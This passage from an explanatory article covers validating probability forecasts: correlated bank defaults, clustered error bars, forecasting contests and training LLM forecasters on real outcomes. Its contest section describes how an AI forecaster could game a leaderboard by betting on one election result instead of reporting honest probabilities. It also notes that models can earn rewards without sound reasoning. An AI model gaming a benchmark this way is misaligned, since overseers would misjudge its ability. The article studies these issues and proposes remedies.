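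| Borrowers | Standard test, independent defaults | Standard test, $\rho = 0.05$, $\psi = 0$ | Standard test, $\rho = 0.05$, $\psi = 0.8$ | Corrected for $\rho$ only, $\psi = 0.8$ | Corrected for $\rho$ and $\psi$, $\psi = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.1% | 21.9% | 25.0% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 34.7% | 33.5% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 36.8% | 34.6% | 11.9% | 4.9% |

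The full correction works, but the simulated supervisor knew the true values of $\rho$ and $\psi$. A real one has to guess them.

Casellina and colleagues then applied the tests to real loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. Each bank sorts its borrowers into rating grades and assigns a PD to each grade, which gives 2,250 observations, each covering one grade in one year. The median grade has 1,140 borrowers. Overall, the banks were cautious. The average PD, weighted by loan size, was 1.2 to 1.9 times the actual default rate in every year.

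Even so, 301 of the 2,250 observations failed the standard binomial test at the 5% level, and they accounted for 16.7% of the banks' exposures (the amounts at risk if borrowers default). The corrected test gave much lower shares:

| Assumed $\rho$ | $\psi = 0.4$ | $\psi = 0.6$ | $\psi = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.1% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.03 | 6.9% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
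| 0.07 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.10 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Casellina and colleagues consider a $\rho$ of 0.05 to 0.10 and a $\psi$ of 0.8 the most realistic, and at these values the share is about 3%. They also estimated how much the banks' overall Tier 1 ratio, which compares their core capital with their risk-weighted assets, would fall if the failing PDs were raised until they passed. The ratio would fall from 15.7% by 0.10 percentage points under the standard test and by 0.04 under the corrected one with $\rho$ at 0.05.

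The 3% figure is on the lenient side. In the paper's version of the model, a higher $\psi$ also makes the economy's swings larger, since the variance of $y_t$ is $1/(1-\psi^2)$. In a test of a single year, setting $\psi$ to 0.8 has the same effect as raising $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.13, or from 0.10 to 0.24. Other researchers scale the shocks so that the variance stays at 1, in which case persistence doesn't change the one-year threshold. Casellina and colleagues acknowledge the difference and don't claim that their version is more realistic, because they wanted to show how far the results can move. Eight years of data, too few to estimate the parameters properly, suggested a $\psi$ of about 0.4. With that value and the same range for $\rho$, the share is between 3.5% and 5.5%.

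Either way, the 16.7% is poor evidence that the banks' PDs were too low. In the simulations with a $\rho$ of 0.05 and 1,000 borrowers in the grade, between 16% and 29% of correct forecasts failed the standard test, while only 13% of the real observations failed it. The eight years also contained no deep, lasting credit crisis, so the low failure rate doesn't show that the PDs would be high enough in one.

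A pass-or-fail test can also be very sensitive to small differences. One grade, with 9,493 borrowers and exposures of about €29 billion, had a PD of 1.54% and a default rate of 1.75%. It failed, which alone added 3.7 percentage points to the share of failing exposures in 2023. Casellina and colleagues calculate that the grade would have passed if its PD had been 0.036 percentage points higher.

### Testing several years together

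One bad year proves little, but several bad years for the same grade are harder to excuse. For this reason Casellina and colleagues also use an order statistic, a value picked by its rank, in this case the second-highest default rate in the record. Using the second-highest keeps one exceptional year from deciding the result. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a single year's default rate is at most $x$, and the $T$ years are independent, then the second-highest rate is at most $x$ with probability

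$$F(x)^T + T\,F(x)^{T-1}\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the probability that every year stays below $x$, and the second is the probability that exactly one year exceeds it. The supervisor sets the total to 95% and solves for $x$. For a PD of 1% and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the threshold rises from 2.27% with eight years of data to 2.66% with fifteen, because a longer record has more chances to include two bad years.

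For 2024 alone, the standard test failed 12.1% of exposures and the corrected test with a $\rho$ of 0.05 and a $\psi$ of 0.8 failed none. The order test, which uses all eight years, failed 16.1%. It found problems in grades with low PDs that the one-year test had missed. But it assumes years are independent. In the simulations, it rejected about 11% of correct forecasts over eight years when $\psi$ was 0.4, so much of the 16.1% may be false alarms.

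Some of the failures at individual banks look more serious. At one bank, between 55% and 85% of exposures failed the standard test every year from 2018 to 2024, while eight of the 45 banks had no failures in any year. A shock common to all the banks can't easily explain that gap, although a shock to one country might.

### Bad forecasts that pass

Widening the band makes the test less likely to reject bad forecasts as well as good ones. Suppose a bank forecasts a PD of 1% for 10,000 borrowers whose true PD is 2%, and $\rho$ is 0.05. The standard test, with its threshold of 125 defaults, rejects this forecast in about seven years out of ten, but it also rejects a correct 1% forecast in about one year out of four. The corrected test, with its threshold of 322, rejects a correct forecast in only one year out of 100, but it rejects the bank's forecast in only about one year out of eight. If $\rho$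 is 0.20, the corrected threshold is higher, and the test rejects the bank's forecast in about one year out of 23.

A test's power is the chance that it catches a wrong forecast. After reviewing the available methods, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision concluded that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration are currently available", and that correlation seemed to rule out developing any. Part of the difficulty is that evidence arrives slowly. A bank can check its model of daily trading losses about 250 times a year, but default rates in lending are annual. Ten years of them count as a long record, and the Basel rules accept five.

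The committee simulated five years of loans to 1,000 borrowers, with true default probabilities half a percentage point above the forecasts (for example, 1.5% instead of 1%). A test at the 5% level that compared average default rates with average forecasts missed the error 37% of the time when defaults were independent and 86% of the time when they were correlated within and between years.

That test's advantage over the corrected binomial test is that nobody has to choose a $\rho$. It treats each year's default rate as a single observation and estimates the size of the shocks from how much the rate varies between years. With only five years of data, though, a supervisor can expect to catch gross errors but not moderate ones. In Tasche's simulation of a similar test with a forecast of 2%, when the true PD was 2.5%, the test rejected the forecast 20% of the time at the 1% level and 30% of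 the time at the 10% level. When the true PD was 5%, it rejected the forecast 99% of the time.

Testing many grades at once makes false alarms more likely. If twenty correct forecasts are each tested at the 5% level, one will be rejected on average. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) proposes corrections for this, and notes that the tests already have low power because defaults are so rare. Stricter thresholds for each grade reduce that power further.

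Researchers have made some progress since 2005. *Validation of Default Probabilities* credits Blöchlinger and Leippold (2011) with a one-year test for correlated defaults that was more powerful than existing ones. Schechtman's *Joint Validation of Credit Rating PDs under Default Correlation* (2017) shifts the burden of proof with tests that limit the chance of approving a wrong model instead of the chance of rejecting a right one. These tests are safer for an overseer who fears a reckless AI lender more than an overcautious one. But they don't add any evidence, so with only a few years of data, many sound models would not be approved.

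Until a better test exists, it is sensible to follow the 2005 study's advice on the binomial test and treat a rejection as an early warning that calls for a closer look at the model, with no automatic penalty. After a rejection, the overseer of an AI loan officer could likewise read the AI's reasoning before changing its reward.

Lending produces a new default rate every year, but Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) find in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to judge forecasts of them by the results.

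### Computing errors by period or event

Whatever test an overseer uses, the error bar on an average score should reflect the number of separate periods or events, not the number of questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this purpose. A cluster is a group of cases that may be correlated with one another, such as all the loans from one year. If $s_i$ is the score on case $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $n$ cases, then

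$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Bigl(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cluster}} (s_i - \bar{s})\Bigr)^2$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one cluster before squaring. If they have different signs, they mostly cancel and the cluster adds little. If a recession pushes them all the same way, they accumulate. When the deviations within clusters are uncorrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error, and when they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Unlike the derivation of the effective sample size, the formula doesn't require every pair of cases in a cluster to have the same correlation.

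Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example, who always reports 3%, forecasts 1,000 loans a year for eight years. The default rate is 2% in seven of those years and 10% in the recession year, so the average Brier score is 0.0291. Treating the 8,000 loans as independent gives a standard error of 0.0018, while clustering them by year gives 0.0088, almost five times as large. The 8,000 loans therefore estimate the average score about as precisely as 330 independent loans would.

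The right cluster isn't always obvious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, uses a benchmark with 1,610 forecasts, but they come from 322 questions that the system answered on five dates each. The five forecasts on one question share an outcome, so they belong in one cluster. Questions that depend on the same election or the same interest-rate decision also belong together.

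Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation alone can't determine whether to cluster standard errors, because cases can be correlated along many dimensions at once. They base the decision on how the data were produced, through sampling or through an experiment. By that reasoning, an overseer who wants to know how an AI will perform in future years has only a sample of a few years and should cluster by year, while one who only wants to know how it did on last year's loans doesn't need to.

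Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a rule of thumb that about 50 clusters are needed. It puts the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. S&P's entire default record, from 1981 to 2024, gives only 44 clusters when grouped by year, and neighbouring years aren't independent. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which each cluster's success rate varies around a common rate.

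With only one cluster, the formula always gives a standard error of zero, however large the shock was that year, because the deviations from the average add up to zero by definition. An overseer with a single year of results therefore has to get the size of the shock from another source, such as older default records or an assumed $\rho$.

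## Why forecasting contests favour bets on the shock

Developers usually score several models on the same questions and keep the one that scores best, and public leaderboards rank companies' systems the same way. Both practices turn scoring into a contest. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average, but a contest rewards first place, and honest forecasts can have a poor chance of winning it.

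Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about next year's policies, and one election with even odds will settle them all. Half the policies go ahead only if party A wins, and the other half only if party B wins. An honest forecaster reports 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25, whoever wins. A bettor assumes that one party will win, and reports 100% for the policies that depend on that party winning and 0% for the rest.

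| Forecaster | Score if A wins | Score if B wins | Average score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Bets on A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Bets on B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

Each bettor's average score is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's. A bettor competing only against the honest forecaster still comes first half the time, and if there is a bettor on each side, one of them always comes first. If five forecasters each pick a party at random, without coordinating, at least one of them is right 97% of the time.

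Smaller bets also beat the honest forecaster half the time. A forecaster who reports 60% and 40% instead of 50% scores either 0.16 or 0.36, which on average is only 0.01 worse than the honest forecaster's score. But when two forecasters bet on the same side and are right, the bolder one beats the more cautious one, so competition pushes the bets towards 0% and 100%.

### Gaming a language model benchmark

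Paleka and colleagues argue that benchmarks for language models have this weakness. Their example is a set of US political questions that depend on a presidential election, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. A good forecaster estimates the probability under each possible election result and averages the two. A forecaster optimized to top the leaderboard treats the election as already decided. It might even pick the less likely result if that would make the other questions easier to predict.

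Their formal version uses coins. A hidden fair coin lands first. If it shows heads, each of $N$ visible flips has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it shows tails, each has a 1/3 chance. Before any flip, the right forecast for each one is therefore 1/2. The contest uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. This score is also proper, and values closer to zero are better. These are the expected scores per flip:

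| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both columns. It can still win if the visible flips split almost evenly, but a longer benchmark makes this less likely. It happens about 14% of the time with 10 flips, about 4% with 100, and practically never with 1,000.

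Paleka and colleagues give evidence that people play this way. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted trying to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner also favoured predictions that few competitors shared, since a correct prediction that many people make leaves them tied near the top.

They have no such evidence about language models and say it is unclear whether current models use these strategies. One reason for doubt is that the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent, and a bet on an election works only if the model sticks to it across most of the questions.

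Selection could still produce the effect without any strategy. If models lean towards different election results because of training quirks, the leaderboard will favour those that happened to lean the right way, and the top score will overstate the winner's ability. How much this matters depends on how much the models differ. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) found that four leading models made the same top pick in 92% of the tournament's 104 matches. Models this similar would mostly gain or lose together in a shock. Yet their returns on virtual bets ranged from −18% to +10%, so models with nearly identical picks can still score very differently.

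### Prizes on human forecasting platforms

A milder form of the problem arises even when questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knows the true distribution of every answer, competes with 30 others for a top-three place. The perfect forecaster places in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raises this to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%.

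In another of their simulations, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it least often, even less often than unskilled forecasters, whose larger errors were occasionally lucky.

Sempere and Lawsen find that the gain from distorting a single question shrinks considerably after about ten questions, so they propose, among other remedies, awarding prizes over many more questions. That works when luck is independent across questions, but it would do nothing in the election example, where one result settles every question.

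Their other main remedy is a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. Suppose each forecaster in the election example gets 100 tickets minus 100 times its Brier score. The honest forecaster always gets 75 tickets, while one bettor gets 100 and the other gets none. The honest forecaster wins the prize 43% of the time, and each bettor wins it 29% of the time.

A lottery changes who gets the prize money, but everyone can still see who scored best. Sempere and Lawsen warn that reputation may matter more than the money, and suggest keeping the winners anonymous. AI companies are unlikely to accept anonymity, since publicity is much of what they gain from a leaderboard.

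### A contest designed for correlated events

Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, study a more formal lottery called Multiplicative Weights. Let $T_i$ be forecaster $i$'s total score, adding up one minus the Brier score over all questions. The contest picks a winner at random, with probabilities

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta T_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta T_j}}$$

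$\eta$ sets how strongly the contest favours high scores. In the election example, the honest forecaster's total is 75, and the bettors' totals are 100 and 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the lucky bettor almost always wins, so before the election each bettor has a 46% chance of winning and the honest forecaster has 8%. With $\eta = 0.01$, the honest forecaster has a 36% chance and each bettor has 32%. Honesty is then the best strategy, but the contest is so random that the bettor who got everything wrong still wins 17% of the time.

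More events can make up for this randomness if they aren't too correlated. Frongillo and colleagues limit the correlation with two numbers, $b$ and $c$. Events have $(b, c)$-block correlation if each one belongs to a block of at most $b$ events that can influence it strongly, and learning the results of all the events outside its block would change its probability by less than $c$. In their example of local US elections, races in the same state form a block because they share ballot measures and statewide contests. Any national swing has to be small enough that learning the results in other states would change a race's probability by less than $c$.

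With $n$ forecasters, the contest picks one whose accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $c$ is $\varepsilon/20$ and the number of events is at least

$$m^* = \frac{400\,b^2 \ln(8n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Accuracy here is one minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. The guarantee also requires a small $\eta$, equal to $\varepsilon/(80b)$, and forecasters who themselves believe that the events have this block structure. Sensible entrants then report probabilities within $\varepsilon/10$ of their beliefs.

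The required number of events grows with the square of the block size. With ten forecasters, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 295,000 for independent events and about 30 million for blocks of ten. At this tolerance, a forecaster who is wrong by 30 percentage points on every question still counts as close to perfect. These event counts are for the worst case, and a real contest may need far fewer. For example, when the blocks are completely separate, blocks of ten leave a tenth as many independent cases, which suggests that ten times as many events should be enough, rather than a hundred times.

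A recession doesn't meet the conditions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the results outside a borrower's block may change that borrower's default probability by at most half a percentage point. But in the one-factor model, the results of thousands of other borrowers reveal the state of the economy, and learning that $Z = -2$ raises the default probability of lender A's borrowers from 2% to 8.3%. Satisfying the definition requires putting nearly all the borrowers in one block, and then no number of loans is large enough.

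It is also hard to tell which winners were lucky. A forecaster who was certain of the election result may have had good evidence, such as a private poll, and deserved to win, but after one election its score would be the same as that of a forecaster who guessed. The guarantee assumes that the true probabilities already include everything anyone could have known.

### How many periods a live ranking rests on

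The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a live contest between AI bots and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the latest standings. The ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the individual ranking, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

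The ranking of this summer's individual entrants rests on one independent period, because everyone answered questions about the same few months. The comparison between the two teams has a longer record. A negative score means that the professionals were ahead:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
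| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

That makes at most six periods. The professionals won all six, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the teams were equally good and the seasons independent. This is fair evidence that the professionals were better over the two years as a whole, but the bots have improved too much since the early seasons for us to judge today's bots by those results. Wilson compared the gap between the teams with the variation between questions, and reports significant wins for the professionals in three of the first four seasons. Those results are less certain than they look if many questions in a season shared a shock that affected the teams differently.

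ForecastBench, another live benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entrants and reported that it and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty, but the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the superforecasters and the newest systems still faced events from different years.

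Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, collected their objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One superforecaster pointed out that with enough entries, an AI would eventually pass the human mark by chance, which is the same selection effect as in the election example. This objection is stronger against a single narrow win than against a result like July's preliminary leaderboard, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on one type of question. But those submissions may have had only about ten days of results each, so a single market surprise could have helped many of them at once.

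### Testing over several separate periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several periods that don't overlap. Each test needs its own forecast date as well as its own outcome dates, so that any one election is unknown in only one test.

Suppose the benchmark in the election example covers several independent elections, each with even odds and 100 questions. A bettor's average Brier score is then the share of elections it gets wrong, so the bettor beats the honest forecaster only if that share is below a quarter.

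| Independent elections | Chance that a given bettor beats the honest forecaster | Chance that at least one of 50 bettors does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 94% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 12% |

A few periods are enough to expose one reckless forecaster, but not to pick a winner from a large field. With 274 bettors, the number of bots in FutureEval this summer, it would take about 50 elections for the chance that any of them beats the honest forecaster to fall below 5%. An overseer can therefore learn more from extra periods by rechecking one or two systems chosen in advance than by ranking everyone again.

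Cautious bets are harder to detect. Over ten elections, a forecaster who reports 60% and 40% beats an honest forecaster 38% of the time. This matters less than it would with bolder bets, because the cautious forecasts are only slightly worse than the honest ones.

The periods also have to be independent, and short rounds close together often aren't. FutureX, for example, is a live benchmark with new questions every week. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that FutureX results vary visibly from week to week, and compares systems by their average rank over many rounds. Averaging reduces the influence of any one week's events, but a recession would affect months of rounds in a row.

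Choosing test days at random is worse still. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reported in December 2026 that in 26 of 28 runs, AI futures-trading agents scored much better on randomly chosen days than in private tests. Tests in chronological order gave smaller gaps, probably because random days fall between days the developers had already used and share those days' market conditions.

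A model's rank can change sharply from one contest period to the next. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a trading contest for AI models, each model started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for about two weeks in late 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists Qwen3 Max first with $12,231 and Grok fifth of six with $4,208. In a later two-week season on technology stocks, Grok 4.2 was the only model to make a profit, according to *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026), a post on 80eight's business blog. The reversal may not be pure luck, since the market and the Grok version had both changed, but neither win is much evidence of skill.

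The main obstacle is a shortage of periods whose outcomes are hidden from the model. A model may already know the outcomes of events from before its training ended, and Paleka and colleagues show that the gap between the end of training and release is shrinking. Searching the web for old evidence can also reveal the answers. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) repeated their searches after the questions had closed. Even with date filters on, the results nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of questions.

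They solve this by saving the search results while each question is still open and replaying them to models later. They also allow at most one question per real-world event, which removes the most obvious source of correlation, but a shock can still affect many events. Their first release covers a single 14-day batch from September 2026, with 144 scored questions. More batches will add periods, but a model may be tested only on batches that opened after its release. A developer that replaces its model every few months will therefore have very few independent periods for judging its current model.

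## What training on realized outcomes teaches a model

The shortage of separate periods affects training as well as testing. A developer who rewards a forecasting model for outcomes needs events whose results it doesn't already know, and most of these come from the months since its training data ended. Such rewards have improved forecasting models a lot, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from short periods.

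### The training loop

In each round of training, the developer gives the model a dated question, samples several rollouts, waits for the event, scores every rollout against the result, and updates the model.

*FutureWorld* runs this loop in real time. At 20:00 each day, the system issues a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model attempts each question four times, each time searching the web at least once and then giving a probability. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the results, rewards each stored attempt with its negative Brier score, and updates the model. Some results arrive late. Over five days, the system found no answer for an average of 36% of questions, which it discarded.

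The LessWrong post *OpenForecaster* explains that waiting for future events would delay useful feedback by weeks. Most developers avoid this delay by asking the model about events that happened after its training data ended, so they can score its forecasts immediately. The model must see only news published before the forecast date.

### Results so far

Outcome rewards have improved models with 3 billion to about 120 billion parameters. The three models in *FutureWorld* have 3 to 8 billion. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on questions generated from news articles. Ye and colleagues trained the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air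 to search for news and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and described the work in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

| System | Training questions | Training period | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 110,000 | Not stated | 3,300 Polymarket questions, period not stated | Brier score 0.214 → 0.193 |
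| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 7 months (July 2024 to January 2025) | 293 Metaculus questions, from February 2025 on | Brier score 0.247 → 0.179 |
| *FutureWorld* | Up to 4,000 | 8 days | 500 questions on one day | Better Brier scores for all three models |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events | 7 months (August 2025 to February 2026) | 230 events over 3 months (March to May 2026) | Brier score 0.731 → 0.626 |
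| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | 17 months (August 2024 to December 2025) | One tournament over 3 months (April to June 2025) | Log-based score 38.6 → 45.8 |

The 2025 paper gives no start or end dates and states only that every training question resolved before the first test question. The questions it quotes are about the Super Bowl and a press conference with the French president, both from February 2025.

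The studies score forecasts on different scales. Ye and colleagues add up squared errors over all the possible answers to a question, so their score can reach 2. Dividing the probability evenly among the answers scored 0.771. On the ordinary Brier scale, a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, and Qwen3-32B was barely better than that before training. After training, it beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Mantic's scale gives 0 for a constant 50% forecast and 100 for perfect foresight. Mantic's trained model scored marginally higher than the best general models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

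Calibration improved the most. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between the predicted probability and how often the events happened. In the 2025 study, training cut this error from 0.118 to 0.042, compared with 0.090 for OpenAI's much larger o1 model. Polymarket's prices also had an error of 0.042, but they were more accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.162.

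### Why outcome rewards are attractive

Outcomes are easy to collect, and they contain information that nobody had when the model made its forecast. *Future-as-Label* contrasts them with rewards from a second model that rereads the same evidence and can pass on its own biases. A proper scoring rule also lets a developer train a model towards the true probability without knowing that probability. The method does not limit the model to the skill of whoever trains it.

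The rewards can improve a model's research as well as its final answer. Ye and colleagues collected the articles that the trained and untrained models found, and gave them to other models that couldn't search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra both forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, by about 0.01 on the Brier scale. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So most of the improvement was in how the model turned evidence into probabilities.

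Some of what the models learn carries over to other tasks. Qwen3-32B trained on computer-generated questions but also improved on human-written questions from Metaculus. *Curating the Future* describes OpenForecaster-8B, a small model that matched much larger ones on events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, including tests of science and factual knowledge.

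Better forecasts may be worth money. In the journal version of their 2025 paper, Turtel and colleagues simulated small bets against Polymarket prices on 1,265 questions, and their best model made $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the market was most unsure. But every model in the comparison made a profit, including the untrained one, so those months or those prices may have favoured the models' bets in general.

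### One outcome for every rollout

*Future-as-Label* argues that GRPO reduces the noise from outcomes by comparing rollouts on the same question, because every rollout had the same information. This is only partly right, since every rollout is also scored against the same outcome.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 70%, and two rollouts report 60% and 80%. The last column averages the two possible results, weighting the first by 0.7 and the second by 0.3.

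| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Reward for reporting 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Group mean | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 80%, mean subtracted | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Advantage of 80%, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the group's mean score removes some of the luck. Both rollouts score better if the event happens, by 0.40 on average, and the subtraction cancels that difference. But if the event happens, the update still favours 80% over 60%, and it would favour 100% over both. If the event doesn't happen, the update favours the lowest number in the group, so no single update targets 70%.

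The model learns the true probability only over many updates. In ten independent events of this kind, about seven happen and each raises the model's estimate by 0.06, while about three don't and each lowers it by 0.14. The increases and decreases both total 0.42, so they cancel.

In a batch from one period, the updates may not cancel. If a common shock raises the share of these events that happen from 70% to 85%, the expected advantage of reporting 80% rises from 0 to +0.03. The updates then raise the model's forecasts until they centre on 85%, which was correct only for that period. A larger group of rollouts wouldn't change where the forecasts settle.

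Even without a common shock, noise from single outcomes can spoil training. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the right answer. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as the percentage chance of a yes and drew yes or no at random, so an answer of 40 counted as 100 in 40% of draws and as 0 in the rest. Levy rewarded a third copy only for correct formatting.

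Levy trained the second copy twice, with different random draws. One run ended closer to the copy that saw the right answers, and the other to the copy that learned only formatting. The result depended on the draws, even though every draw was fair.

For real events, Levy therefore preferred to reward closeness to prediction market prices, which change less at random than results do. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* reports much larger gains after switching from prices to real outcomes. Its author also found that prices gave more stable training, but switched because prices have limits and biases of their own. The author also changed the model and the research tools, so the switch may not explain all of the gains, and the test used 100 questions from a single tournament. Another way to reduce the noise is to use an average of past outcomes in similar situations as the reward.

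A good score doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in most other tasks. When a question has only two possible results, a poor argument often still leads to a forecast on the right side of 50%.

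### Dividing by the standard deviation

The last row of the table shows a fault unrelated to common shocks. It arises because the original GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With two rollouts, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, which is 0.06 if the event happens and 0.14 if it doesn't. The division turns both advantages into 1.

The larger penalty for an overconfident miss therefore disappears. Seven pushes up now outweigh three equal pushes down, so the expected push towards 80% is +0.4, even though 60% and 80% are equally far from the truth. The same happens if the rollouts report 80% and 98%. Subtracting the mean alone would push the model away from 98% by 0.034 on average, but after the division the expected push towards 98% is again +0.4. Every such comparison pushes the model, on average, towards the more likely result, so it ends up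 at the extreme.

Larger groups have the same problem, and Ye and colleagues calculate the distorted probability at which the update aims. The update in effect divides the true chance of each result by how widely the group's rewards would spread if that result occurred. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a true probability $p$, and the rollouts' forecasts bunch closely around $m$. For a large group, their formula then implies a target $\tilde{p}$ with

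$$\frac{\tilde{p}}{1-\tilde{p}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

This holds for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If the model already reports the correct 70%, the update pushes its forecasts towards 84%. Once they reach 84%, the next update pushes them towards 93%, and so on towards 100%.

In lending, the drift is downward instead. A model that correctly reports a 3% probability of default would get a target of 0.1%. Even in a recession year, when 10% of these borrowers default, the target would be only 0.3%. A model trained this way would therefore learn to report almost no risk for any borrower.

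Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this fault in experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, giving each category its own true probability, and used the logarithmic score as the reward to train a minimal model that could report anything from 1% to 99%. With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above it.

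They then trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on results from gene-editing experiments. The model had to estimate the chance that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The table also includes results for PPO and RLOO, two training methods that subtract a baseline but don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
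|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the fault. The model also got worse at ranking events, because it gave the same number to events with quite different risks. On the simulated data, the division reduced the Gini ratio from about 64% to 50%.

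Bereket and Leskovec's fix is to leave out the division. When Turtel and colleagues did this in their 2025 study, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% to 7.9%, while the Brier score improved only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.206. But the division keeps the size of the updates steady. Without it, some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text.

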